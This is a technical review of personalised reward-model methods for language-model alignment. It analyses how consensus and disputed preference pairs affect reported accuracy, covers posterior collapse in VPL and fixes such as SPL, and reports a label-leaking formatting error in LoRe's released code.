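If 90% of the pairs in a dataset are consensus pairs, a model that gets all of them right but does no better than chance on the disputed pairs scores 95%. A personalised model that is right on 98% of consensus pairs and 70% of disputed pairs scores 95.2%. The scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, although the personalised model has learned a good deal about individual users and is slightly worse at predicting the preferences they share.

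When users are less consistent, even perfect personalisation raises the overall score only slightly. If everyone picks their preferred response 90% of the time, a perfect shared model scores 86% and a perfect personalised model scores 90%.

Poddar and colleagues' pets dataset shows the same effect. Its two groups of simulated users disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals, dog–cat. The shared model's accuracy was 94.92% on the full dataset and 63.27% on the version with only dog–cat pairs, while VPL scored 100% on both.

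If the six pairings are equally common, a shared model that gets all five consensus pairings right scores at least 83% overall. The overall score of 94.92% then implies that it was right on about 70% of dog–cat pairs. It could do better than 50% on these pairs because one group was larger, so always choosing that group's favourite was right more than half the time.

VPL's perfect score depended on receiving informative comparisons. It identified each user from one to four answers, all choices between dogs and cats, and any one of these reveals the user's group. If the answers had come from random pairings, with sets of one, two, three and four answers equally common, 65% of the sets would have contained no dog–cat choice. If VPL had chosen the larger group's favourite for those sets and been right 70% of the time, its accuracy would have been about 81% on dog–cat pairs and 97% on the full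 dataset. Its lead over the shared model on the full dataset would have shrunk from 5 points to about 2.

Poddar and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated task in which a robot learns where users keep kitchen objects. Some questions concerned objects that all users put in the same place, so asking more questions made VPL more accurate by raising the chance of including a useful one.

### The cost of a flexible model when users agree

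The warning from Barreto and colleagues that personalisation may need more data when users agree comes from a bound on the error of the model that fits the training data best. For a finite set of candidate models and a large number of raters m, the bound is roughly

error ≤ lowest possible error + 2√(2gv / m), with g = ln(2|C| / δ).

Here "error" means average loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. |C| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. v has two parts. The first is how much the loss varies within a user's comparisons, divided by the number of comparisons per user. The second is how much the average loss varies between users.

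A set of models that can distinguish between users includes every shared model and many others, so |C| is larger. When users disagree, the larger set may contain a much better model, which reduces the first term. When all users have the same preferences, the best model is a shared one, so the first term stays the same. The second term can't shrink and will generally grow.

For example, suppose the developer divides users into two groups and fits a separate reward function to each. If there are |C| possible functions, there are |C|² possible combinations, so g roughly doubles. If v is unchanged, the developer needs about twice as many raters to get the same bound. This is intuitive because each function is fitted to data from only half of the raters.

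The result is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a flexible model will perform worse in practice. Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on data from a single simulated user who cared only about honesty. Its accuracy was 77.16%, compared with 77.04% for a standard reward model, so the added flexibility didn't reduce accuracy in this test. But with only one user, the test couldn't show whether VPL would treat random variation between people as differences in taste.

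The risk is greater when the model fits several weights to each person's answers. Under a standard large-sample approximation, estimating d weights from N answers adds about d/(2N) nats to the expected loss on each new comparison. With six weights and 15 answers, that is 0.2 nats. In the example with 90% consensus pairs, perfect knowledge of every user's tastes would reduce the expected loss by only 0.07 nats per comparison on average. Fifteen answers are too few for the approximation to be accurate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that fitting the weights freely would increase the loss overall.

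A penalty on personal deviations reduces this problem by keeping each user close to the shared reward function, but also makes real differences harder to learn. Even with a penalty, Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting deviations to five answers per new user lowered accuracy on Community Alignment by 1.2 percentage points.

### How to report accuracy

A single accuracy figure combines three quantities:

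overall accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on consensus pairs + d × accuracy on disputed pairs,

where d is now the share of disputed pairs. Researchers should report all three, for both the personalised model and a shared one. Readers could then see whether a gain came from predicting individual tastes or from learning the common preferences better. They could also estimate how much the gain would matter in a dataset with a different share of disputed pairs.

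Identifying consensus pairs requires several judgements of each pair. If a population splits evenly on a pair, three random annotators will all agree 25% of the time, but ten will all agree only 0.2% of the time. Community Alignment is useful because at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

Apparent agreement can be misleading when few people judge each pair. In Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic dataset, users disagreed on 37% of distinct pairs. If the other 63% had all been consensus pairs, a perfect shared model would have been right at least 81% of the time. The shared direction they fitted was right only 52% of the time, probably because many pairs looked undisputed only by chance.

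Researchers should also use separate judgements for sorting the pairs and for scoring models on them. If they use the same labels for both, the unanimous group contains no mistakes by construction, and a single careless answer moves a pair into the disputed group. A shared model will then look better than it is on the first group and worse than it is on the second.

Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for some users as well as for some pairs. A shared model that is right 90% of the time for seven users and 33% of the time for an eighth has an average accuracy of 83%. Dong and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each user, and count someone as a minority user if the majority vote matches their choices less than half the time.

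For datasets such as PRISM, in which people didn't judge the same pairs, Eldagla and colleagues instead score each user's held-out comparisons twice, first with the reward function fitted to that user and then with one fitted to a randomly chosen other user. Comparisons on which both functions favour the same response add equally to both scores, so any difference must come from comparisons on which the functions disagree. In their synthetic dataset, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the user's own function than with another user's.

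## What can be done with a dataset that is already collected?

A developer who can't collect more answers can still choose which pairs to train on, how to weight them and what else to reward in training. These choices can help a personalised model learn where people disagree from a dataset of mostly consensus pairs. Some of them also make the model worse at learning the preferences everyone shares.

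### Removing the consensus pairs

The simplest option is to delete the consensus pairs, as Poddar and colleagues did with UltraFeedback. Their UF-P-2 dataset contains the roughly 4,000 pairs left for two simulated users, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty. UF-P-4 adds users who care about instruction-following and truthfulness. In both datasets, each user prefers the response that GPT-4 scored higher on the quality that user cares about. For UF-P-4, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, then dropped a pair from a user's data if both responses had the same score on that user's quality. This left about 7,500 pairs per user, including some on which two or three of the users agree.

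After filtering, any answer in UF-P-2 that is right for one user is wrong for the other, so a shared model must score about 50%. Poddar and colleagues' shared model scored 49.84%, compared with 74.75% for variational preference learning (VPL), their encoder-based personalised model. But these pairs make up only 6% of the original dataset. If the two models were equally accurate on the rest, VPL's 25-point lead would shrink to about 1.6 points on the full dataset.

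Barreto and colleagues applied a similar filter when they used reward models in place of users, keeping only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the rest. A predictor that gives the same answer for every reward model can then match at most 62.5% of the choices with eight reward models, or 70% with ten.

The filter also used the preference labels from the reward model that simulated the new user in each test. If the eight reward models split four to four on a pair, then whichever one simulates the new user, the other seven split four to three against its label. A shared model that has learned the majority label is therefore wrong on that pair in every test. Filtering only on the labels from the seven training models would avoid this bias.

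Filtering for disputed pairs requires several judgements of each pair, so it isn't possible for PRISM. With only a few judgements per pair, many of the pairs that pass the filter only look disputed. Suppose 10% of pairs split the population evenly, everyone picks their preferred response 90% of the time, and two people judge each pair. Keeping only the pairs on which the two differ raises the share of disputed pairs from 10% to 24%. The other 76% are consensus pairs on which one person made a mistake. With eight judgements per pair, keeping only the pairs with at least three dissenters raises the share to 67%.

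The mistaken pairs also distort what the model learns about shared preferences. In each pair, both responses have one vote, so training pushes the gap between their rewards towards zero, even though 90% of people would choose the same one.

Even a perfect filter removes most of the evidence about what everyone wants. If Ana and Ben's remaining pairs differ only in formality, the data no longer show that both of them value accuracy. A model with a penalty on large weights would set the weight on accuracy to zero and score a formal wrong answer above a casual right one for Ana. It could also fail to learn that users want dangerous requests refused, if the original users all agreed about that.

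A developer can reduce this drawback by using the filtered pairs to work out who the user is and training the reward function on all the pairs. With their full pets dataset, Poddar and colleagues gave the encoder only dog–cat choices but trained the reward network on all six pairings.

### When a model ignores the user vector

Keeping the consensus pairs makes it easier for a model to do well without using the user vector. In posterior collapse, VPL's encoder outputs nearly the same means and standard deviations for every user, and the reward network learns to ignore them.

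Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identified this failure in VPL. One of their tests replaces the user vector with random noise, which hardly changes a collapsed model's predictions. Another counts "active units", the entries of the vector whose mean varies noticeably across users.

They trained VPL on their own versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three strengths of the penalty κ. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units in any of the six settings, and its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a shared model's. On UF-P-2, it collapsed only with the weakest penalty. With the 8-billion-parameter model and a stronger penalty, 91% of the units were active, but VPL scored 62.66% compared with the shared model's 62.59%, which suggests that a user vector can vary a great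 deal without helping to predict users' choices.

### Do consensus pairs cause the collapse?

Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the reward network learns to ignore the encoder's output. Noisy feedback and complicated texts make that output unstable, and the network also receives the whole prompt and response, which may be enough to predict the choice. The second explanation can only hold for pairs on which users tend to agree, so these consensus pairs are a plausible contributor, although Kim and Kim don't test this.

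They also don't say whether they removed consensus pairs, but they probably kept them. If both types of user judge the same pairs and disagree on all of them, a shared model scores 50%. Theirs scores 62% on UF-P-2, so the types must agree on at least about a quarter of the pairs. The training data also contain 27,818 examples per type in both datasets, whereas Poddar and colleagues' filter left a different number of pairs in each.

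VPL beat a shared model by 25 points on the filtered UF-P-2 but by 0.1 points on Kim and Kim's version. On UF-P-4, it led by 8 points on the filtered version and trailed by 0.3 on Kim and Kim's. We would expect this if consensus pairs encourage collapse, but the two teams also used different language models and penalties. Adding consensus pairs would have reduced the lead somewhat even without a collapse.

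The pets dataset provides some evidence that consensus pairs don't fully explain why the encoder collapses. VPL scored 100% on Poddar and colleagues' full version, in which five of the six pairings were consensus pairs. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the encoder worked with the smaller Llama model but collapsed with the larger one. Their shared models scored only 57% to 61%, close to the 63% that Poddar and colleagues reported for dog–cat pairs alone, so Kim and Kim probably used only those pairs. If so, the encoder can collapse without any consensus pairs in the data. Noisy labels don't seem necessary either, since VPL collapsed on UF-P-4 both before and after Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

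The penalty is also too weak to make ignoring the vector the best solution. In the earlier example with 10% disputed pairs, knowing a user's tastes would reduce the average loss by up to 0.07 nats per comparison. At Kim and Kim's strongest setting, κ = 0.00003, a vector that contains one nat of information adds 0.00003 to the loss, less than 1/2,000 of that reduction. More likely, training never finds a useful vector.

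Consensus pairs could contribute to this collapse by making useful training examples rare. In this example, the vector helps only if the pair to be predicted is disputed and the user's other answers include at least one on a disputed pair. If the encoder receives eight random answers, both conditions hold for 5.7% of training examples. They would hold for all examples if a perfect filter removed the consensus pairs. A direct test would add consensus pairs to a fixed set of disputed pairs and record when VPL collapses.

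### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim based their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on an experiment with models that had not collapsed. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair a user had answered, which creates an imaginary user who always answers the other way. A working encoder gave the two users means with nearly opposite signs and almost identical variances, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same means and variances.

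SPL makes three changes to VPL:

1. **A mirrored encoder.** Let μ and ℓ be the encoder's means and log-variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the swapped user. SPL adds the loss

   L_guide = ½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + ½η[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)],

   where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The part that depends on the means is 0 if they are exact opposites and 1 if they are identical, which penalises a collapsed encoder. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1.

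2. **A more flexible distribution.** VPL draws the user vector from a normal distribution, which has one peak and so represents distinct groups of users poorly. SPL starts with such a draw, z₀, and transforms it twice:

   z_k = m_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) ⊙ z_{k−1}.

Here m_k and s_k are neural networks, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The encoder also produces an extra list of numbers, c for the real user and c′ for the swapped one. The difference c_d = (c − c′)/2 changes sign when the answers are swapped, while the average c_s = (c + c′)/2 stays the same. So c_d, which carries the direction of a user's preferences, controls the shift, and c_s, which carries background information, controls the scaling.

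3. **A different way to use the vector.** SPL's reward network uses the user vector to rescale and shift the numbers that represent a response. This lets the network rely less on the vector when it is uncertain.

The complete loss is

−log σ(reward gap) + κ · KL + λ · L_guide,

with λ = 0.00001 in the main experiments.

| Dataset | Base model | Shared model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 3 billion parameters | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% |
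| UF-P-2 | 8 billion parameters | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% |
| UF-P-4 | 3 billion parameters | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% |
| UF-P-4 | 8 billion parameters | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% |

SPL did not collapse with any of the three penalty strengths. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, 96% of its units were active.

Of SPL's three parts, the flexible distribution seems to matter most. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, VPL still collapsed when only the guidance loss was added, with an accuracy of 57.18%. Adding only the flexible distribution raised accuracy to 59.10%, and adding both raised it to 62.14%. But the flexible distribution and the new reward network reached 62.08% without the guidance loss, so the guidance loss added little once the other two parts were in place. It mattered more with the smaller model, where leaving it out lowered accuracy by 3 points. A version of SPL that didn't separate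 c_d from c_s was about 2 points less accurate with either model.

When most pairs are consensus pairs, the swapped user is an unrealistic model of disagreement. Ana's weights are 2 on accuracy and 1 on formality, so swapping all her answers produces a user with weights of −2 and −1, who prefers inaccurate answers. Ben, a real user who disagrees with her, has weights of 2 and −1. An encoder could therefore satisfy the guidance loss by detecting that real users choose accurate answers and swapped users don't, without distinguishing Ana from Ben. Swapping only the disputed pairs would avoid this, but the developer would have to know which pairs are disputed.

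SPL is also less accurate when it has very few answers from each user. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model only two to four answers per user on UF-P-4, its accuracy fell from 61.56% to 58.12%, which is about 1 point above a shared model's. All of these tests used simulated users whose types were already in the training data.

### Keeping a general term in the loss

Another way to use every pair is to train the shared and individual parts of the reward function together. Li and colleagues' loss for P-RLHF combines a user-specific term, weighted by α, with a generic one. When users agree on a pair, both terms push the scores in the same direction. When they disagree, the generic term settles near the average opinion, and the user's vector can capture how that user differs from it.

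Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on their three datasets, and this one gave the most accurate reward model on each. It improved on a separate reward model for each person by up to 6%, probably because it also learns from other people's answers, which helps when a person has given few.

The general term protects shared preferences, but it doesn't make the model use the user vectors. If every user's vector equals the generic one, the two terms are identical and the loss is that of a shared model. The general term also reduces how much the model learns about individuals from disputed pairs. With α = 0.5, a user's offset from the generic vector gets half the gradient it would without the general term.

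### Giving disputed pairs more or less weight

A filter effectively gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0. A developer could instead multiply each pair's loss by a weight that rises with the estimated disagreement. If 10% of pairs are disputed, weighting each one nine times as heavily as a consensus pair would give the two groups equal total weight without discarding any data.

The weights must not depend on the answer that the model is learning to predict. If a pair gets extra weight because the user gave an unexpected answer, the user's mistakes will get extra weight too, which creates the same bias as a filter based on two judgements. The developer can avoid this by estimating disagreement from other people's answers. For datasets with one judgement per pair, the estimate could come from a reward model that outputs distributions, since Zhang and colleagues found that such models are better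 at identifying pairs that annotators disagree on.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. Like LoRe, its model, VRF, treats a user's reward as a weighted average of several shared reward functions. But VRF represents each user as a normal distribution instead of a single point, with a variance that shrinks as the user answers more questions. Each shared reward function also has a distribution, and the function gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's.

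For a comparison, let g_k be the reward gap according to shared function k, and w_k the user's weight on that function. VRF calculates the average gap and how much the functions disagree:

m = Σ w_k g_k and v = Σ w_k (g_k − m)².

The loss is then

−log σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, and one favours response A by 3 while the other favours B by 3. Then m = 0 and v = 9, and the gradient with respect to the average gap is 0.23. If both functions gave a gap of 0, v would be 0 and the gradient would be 0.5. Disagreement between the functions therefore more than halves the pair's influence. Once all of the user's weight is on one function, v is 0 and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss applies.

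This keeps the shared functions from changing too much in response to choices by people whose tastes the model hasn't yet learned. The drawback is that pairs on which the functions disagree are often the ones that would reveal the user's tastes. The formula also doesn't distinguish mixed tastes from uncertainty. A user who values two qualities equally will have a high v on such pairs no matter how many questions they answer.

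Even so, the adjusted loss helped on all three datasets that Lee and colleagues tested. The table gives average accuracy over known and new users.

| Dataset | Shared model | VRF with the ordinary loss | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, very diverse users | 90.4% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per known user | 60.9% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 58.2% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, VRF was less accurate than a shared model until it used the adjusted loss. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies, differing by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the shared model.

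### Learning from responses that nobody has judged

Responses are much easier to produce than judgements. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pool of unlabelled responses that are not linked to any user. The reward model predicts which ones each user would like, then trains on these predictions, known as pseudo-labels.

Bradley–Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both rankings are correct, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the chosen response to the second. No threshold on these scores could separate responses the user likes from ones the user dislikes.

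PerSPL deals with this as follows:

1. It trains a personalised reward model on the labelled pairs, with an added penalty on the square of each pair's average score. This pulls every pair towards an average of zero. In the example, both pairs would become 0.5 and −0.5.
2. For each user, it fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the user chose a response with that score.
3. It applies the curve to unlabelled responses. Those with a high probability count as liked, those with a low probability count as disliked, and it ignores the rest.
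4. It trains a new reward model on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together, and then repeats the process.

The penalty was essential. On two datasets with two settings each, adding pseudo-labels without it lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. With the penalty, the pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, the gain was only 0 to 0.6 points.

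Xu and colleagues compared eight methods on four datasets, and PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on each. On real choices from Chatbot Arena, PerSPL scored 83% for known users and 81% for new ones, while a shared model scored 80% and 78%. Each group had only 19 users, and the results varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs.

Pseudo-labels can't reveal a taste that the model hasn't already learned from the user's real answers. Two users get different pseudo-labels for the same response only if the model already scores it differently for them. In a dataset dominated by consensus pairs, the most confident pseudo-labels will often be for responses that almost everyone likes or dislikes. The extra data may then mainly improve the shared part of the reward function, which is useful but isn't personalisation. Training each user's model on another user's pseudo-labels would show how much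 of the gain is personal.

How much the method helps also depends on which language models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a test on Personal-LLM with a fifth of the labels reversed, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fitting a model more closely to individuals can make it worse at judgements on which people should agree. Dong and colleagues measured this with RewardBench, a set of comparisons that tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Personalisation reduced safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, a drop they call the "personalization tax". The drop occurred in all four types of personalised reward model in their summary, including the model with a general term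 in its loss, so that term doesn't fully protect shared standards.

The pairs in RewardBench would ideally be consensus pairs. A developer who trains only on disputed pairs removes the data that would teach a model to judge consensus pairs correctly, and may not notice the resulting errors if the test set was filtered the same way. The simplest precaution is to keep consensus pairs in both the training and test sets, and to check every personalised model's accuracy on them.

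Poddar and colleagues suggest letting a system's designer list topics on which the model should not personalise. They also note that VPL's distribution over user vectors could help identify unusual users, for whom the system might fall back on more widely shared values. This could catch someone who deliberately trains the model to approve harmful answers, but it would also catch people with unusual but harmless tastes.

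Barreto and colleagues propose adding hand-written measures of qualities such as safety and factuality to the learned features. A developer could then fix the weights on those measures for everyone. They also suggest using the personalised reward model only to choose among responses that a well-behaved language model has already written. If all the candidates are accurate and safe, the choice will mostly affect things like style. Training the language model itself on personal rewards removes this protection, because the model can learn to write responses it would not have produced before.

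A developer can also limit the size of the personal part of the reward. If it can change the difference in reward between two responses by at most 2, a user's tastes can't reverse any preference that the shared reward model predicts with a probability above 88%, though they can still decide closer cases. The limit only protects standards that the shared model has learned, so its training data must include the pairs that everyone agrees on.

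## Do personalised models predict real people better than a shared model?

Personalised models clearly outperform shared ones on simulated users whose tastes conflict. On real people's choices, the reported gains range from zero to about 6 percentage points. It is often unclear whether a gain comes from learning individual preferences or from learning shared preferences better.

### The same methods on simulated users and on people

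Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on two simulated datasets and on TL;DR, whose labels come from five people. The table gives accuracy with the largest training set they tried for each dataset. GPO (group preference optimisation) trains a small network to predict what a user will choose from their earlier choices.

| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Personal-LLM (simulated) | TL;DR (people) |
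|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, P-RLHF beat the shared model by 37 points. Personalisation also helped the one simulated user in Personal-LLM who usually disagreed with the majority. The shared model predicted that user's choices 35% of the time, compared with 57% for P-RLHF and 71% for a separate model.

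Most methods scored between 62% and 65% on TL;DR, and the pretrained reward model did slightly better than the shared model trained on the annotators' own choices. Separate models trailed the shared model by 2 points, but they led by 2 points when Dong and colleagues started from a pretrained reward model instead of a plain language model. Differences this small therefore depend on the set-up.

P-RLHF's 4-point lead on TL;DR is the exception, but it may not come from personalisation. When Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on the same kind of data, accuracy rose about as much for workers who only had the generic user vector. The shared model was also only 64% accurate, while the annotators agree often enough that a good shared model could probably reach at least 77%. It was therefore still getting many shared preferences wrong, and anything that helps a model learn those preferences will raise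 its accuracy, even if it learns nothing about individuals.

### Removing the personal part of a trained model

Eldagla and colleagues use Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to split each user vector into a population term w̄ and a personal term δ_u. To test what the personal term contributes, they set every δ_u to zero after training and measure how much accuracy changes.

RBD builds on LoRe but allows negative weights, so one feature can represent two people with opposite tastes, whereas LoRe needs two opposing features. On simulated users, RBD scored 89.0% with one feature, while LoRe scored 50.9% with one and 88.8% with two.

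RBD minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²).

Here V w̄ is the population direction, the list of weights that the average user gives to the numbers representing a response. V δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and the average user's. Separate penalties let a developer restrict the personal terms without weakening the shared one.

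The main test used 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns, so comparisons from one turn never appeared in both the training and test data. A frozen reward model, Skywork, turned each response into 4,096 numbers.

Skywork itself predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67.0%. LoRe reached 99.5% on its training data but only about 61% on the held-out data, a sign of severe overfitting. Setting RBD's personal terms to zero lowered its accuracy by 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, or about 6 of the 9,010 held-out comparisons, so essentially all of its 3-point gain over Skywork came from the population direction.

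The result survived several checks:

- **Weaker and stronger penalties.** The personal terms made no reliable difference at any of nine values of λ_δ, including zero.
- **Users with more data.** There was no gain for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.
- **Different groups of people.** Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction.

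Adapting the model to new users didn't help either. For 60 users left out of training, the team kept the features and the population term fixed and fitted only δ_u.

| Answers from each new user | Population direction only | With a fitted personal term | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
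| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

On PRISM, with 1,029 users, a direction fitted to the user was no more accurate than one fitted to a randomly chosen other user.

### Could RBD have detected real differences?

A null result could also mean that the method can't find personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on synthetic data from 60 simulated users with known preferences. Each user likes some of ten qualities and dislikes others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and all users judged responses from this same pool. If each user had received responses written to their own taste, a shared model could have scored well just by recognising those responses. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time.

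This control is easier than it sounds. With only one feature, RBD can rank responses in one order or the reverse, so it can only split users into two groups with opposite rankings. It still scored 89%, which means that most of the planted disagreement was between two such groups. Even with more features, RBD matched only about half of the simulated users to their own planted direction.

The other control used real PRISM responses and 15 comparisons per user. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, removed any existing preference along it, and altered the numbers so that half of the users preferred responses further in that direction and half preferred the opposite. Directions fitted to individual users were right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. Without the added preference, individual directions were right 54% of the time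 and the shared direction 57%.

The planted preference was very strong. It shifted the difference between two responses by half the typical distance between them, about 32 times the 1/64 that a random direction usually accounts for in 4,096 dimensions. The only other strength tested was eight times larger. RBD can therefore find groups of users with strongly opposed preferences from 15 answers per user, but the controls don't show how weak a preference can be before RBD misses it. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the real data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones that the features represent differently.

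### A formatting error in LoRe's code

While preparing this comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a serious error in the code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe. The code stored chosen responses as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. Converting them to model inputs therefore added brackets, quotation marks and commas to the rejected responses. A model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation in both the training and test data.

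Correcting the format cut LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly what the pretrained reward model scores on PRISM without further training. Eldagla and colleagues say they traced the higher published accuracies to the formatting error through private correspondence with LoRe's creators.

The error also stopped LoRe from personalising. Every feature converged on the direction that detects the formatting. Because each user's weights in LoRe add up to 1, identical features give every user the same reward function.

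The released code also loaded the pretrained reward model incorrectly. It took a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of the weights that produce the score, so a baseline computed this way would not have measured the pretrained model's accuracy.

Later papers that reused LoRe's data preparation could contain the same formatting error. Two papers that compare new methods with LoRe show no sign of it. Xu and colleagues ran the released implementation of LoRe on their own data splits, where it scored 65% to 68% on TL;DR and 78% to 81% on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues report 60.0% for LoRe on PRISM, just below their shared model. These scores would probably have been much higher if punctuation had revealed the answers. Any other paper that reused LoRe's prepared PRISM data, or quoted its original accuracies, needs checking. An accuracy near 98% is itself suspicious, because people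 don't repeat their own choices that reliably.

### The reported gains on people

Several other studies found that personalised models predicted people's choices better than a shared model did. The table shows the best personalised model in each, with RBD for comparison. The figures for Lee and colleagues and for Xu and colleagues are averages over known and new users.

| Study | Data | Shared model | Personalised model |
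|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | TL;DR, 5 annotators | 64% | 68% |
| Xu and colleagues | TL;DR, 40 annotators | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, 38 users | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | TL;DR, 40 annotators | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM, 1,246 people | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, 89 test users | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, 378 test users | 63.5% | 64.0% |
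| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, 200 users | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The largest gain, almost 6 points for PerSPL on TL;DR, is partly due to a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' shared model was barely more accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from, which scored about 64.6%. The shared model's accuracy also varied by 3 to 4 points between training runs. It was trained on at most 3,000 comparisons, with each response represented by 4,096 numbers, so it may have overfitted. RBD's population direction, which was trained with a penalty to prevent overfitting, improved on its pretrained model by 3 to 4 points on PRISM and Community Alignment without personalisation.

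Training details also matter a lot on this dataset. PerSPL's reward function has the same form as LoRe's. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the labelled comparisons alone, without pseudo-labels or the penalty on average scores, it was right 69.0% of the time for known users. LoRe was right 65.2% of the time and the shared model 64.4%. The two personalised models therefore differed by almost 4 points, while LoRe beat the shared model by less than 1.

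On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL leads by about 3 points, measured on 571 test comparisons. Xu and colleagues' confidence interval for its overall lead excludes zero, but they calculated it by resampling five training runs. Retraining on the same 38 people would therefore probably give a similar result, but the interval doesn't show that other people would see the same gain.

The choice of baseline matters a lot in Ryan and colleagues' results. Their personas and examples raised the accuracy of a prompted language model by 3 to 5 points, but a shared reward model trained on the same sources did much better than the prompted model. With an 8-billion-parameter model on PRISM, the shared reward model scored 64.3%, while the personalised methods GPO, VPL and PAL scored between 54% and 58%. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the personalised methods, because they were trained on a filtered part of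 the dataset and the shared model was trained on all of it. But the test included only response pairs on which five automated judges disagreed, which should have favoured personalisation.

Adding personas to the shared reward model's training data is a fairer test, since the models with and without personas then learn from the same choices. Accuracy rose slightly in three of six settings and fell or stayed the same in the others. All the changes were within the margins of error, which were about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 2 for PRISM.

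### Does the gain depend on knowing the user?

If a model's advantage comes from learning about individuals, the advantage should grow as those individuals answer more questions. Ryan and colleagues found that the accuracy of prompted language models on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison, up to 15 comparisons. Some of this gain may come from learning the user's preferences, but examples also show a language model what kind of judgement the task requires. Giving the model another user's examples would separate the two effects.

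Lee and colleagues' results on PRISM are harder to explain by personalisation. Their model, VRF, had its largest lead over the next-best method, 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each new user. Since one comparison reveals little about a person, VRF more likely learned better shared reward functions or a better guess about a typical user. Its gain over the shared model was also about the same for new users as for known ones.

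PReF's human evaluation tested whether people like personalised responses, not whether the model predicts their choices. Shenfeld and colleagues report a 67% win rate over GPT-4o's default responses, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If they calculated this margin across the 28 volunteers, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points. With 15 comparisons per volunteer, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the personalised responses probably suited some volunteers much better than others.

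Even so, a generic change in style could also beat GPT-4o's default for most people and annoy a few. Shenfeld and colleagues report much larger gains on PRISM, but language models supplied the preference labels and judged the responses, so those gains are not evidence about real people.

### A benchmark of personal requirements

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models in *Personalized RewardBench* on 2,830 questions from people whose earlier posts are available. Each question has a rubric listing what the person who asked it wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it, and a reward model was correct if it scored the first higher.

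Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. The chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for how well they met the rubric, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected responses also scored lower on general quality. On questions about society and culture, for example, their helpfulness averaged 4.30, compared with 4.97 for the chosen ones. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the pairs differ only in how well they fit the user.

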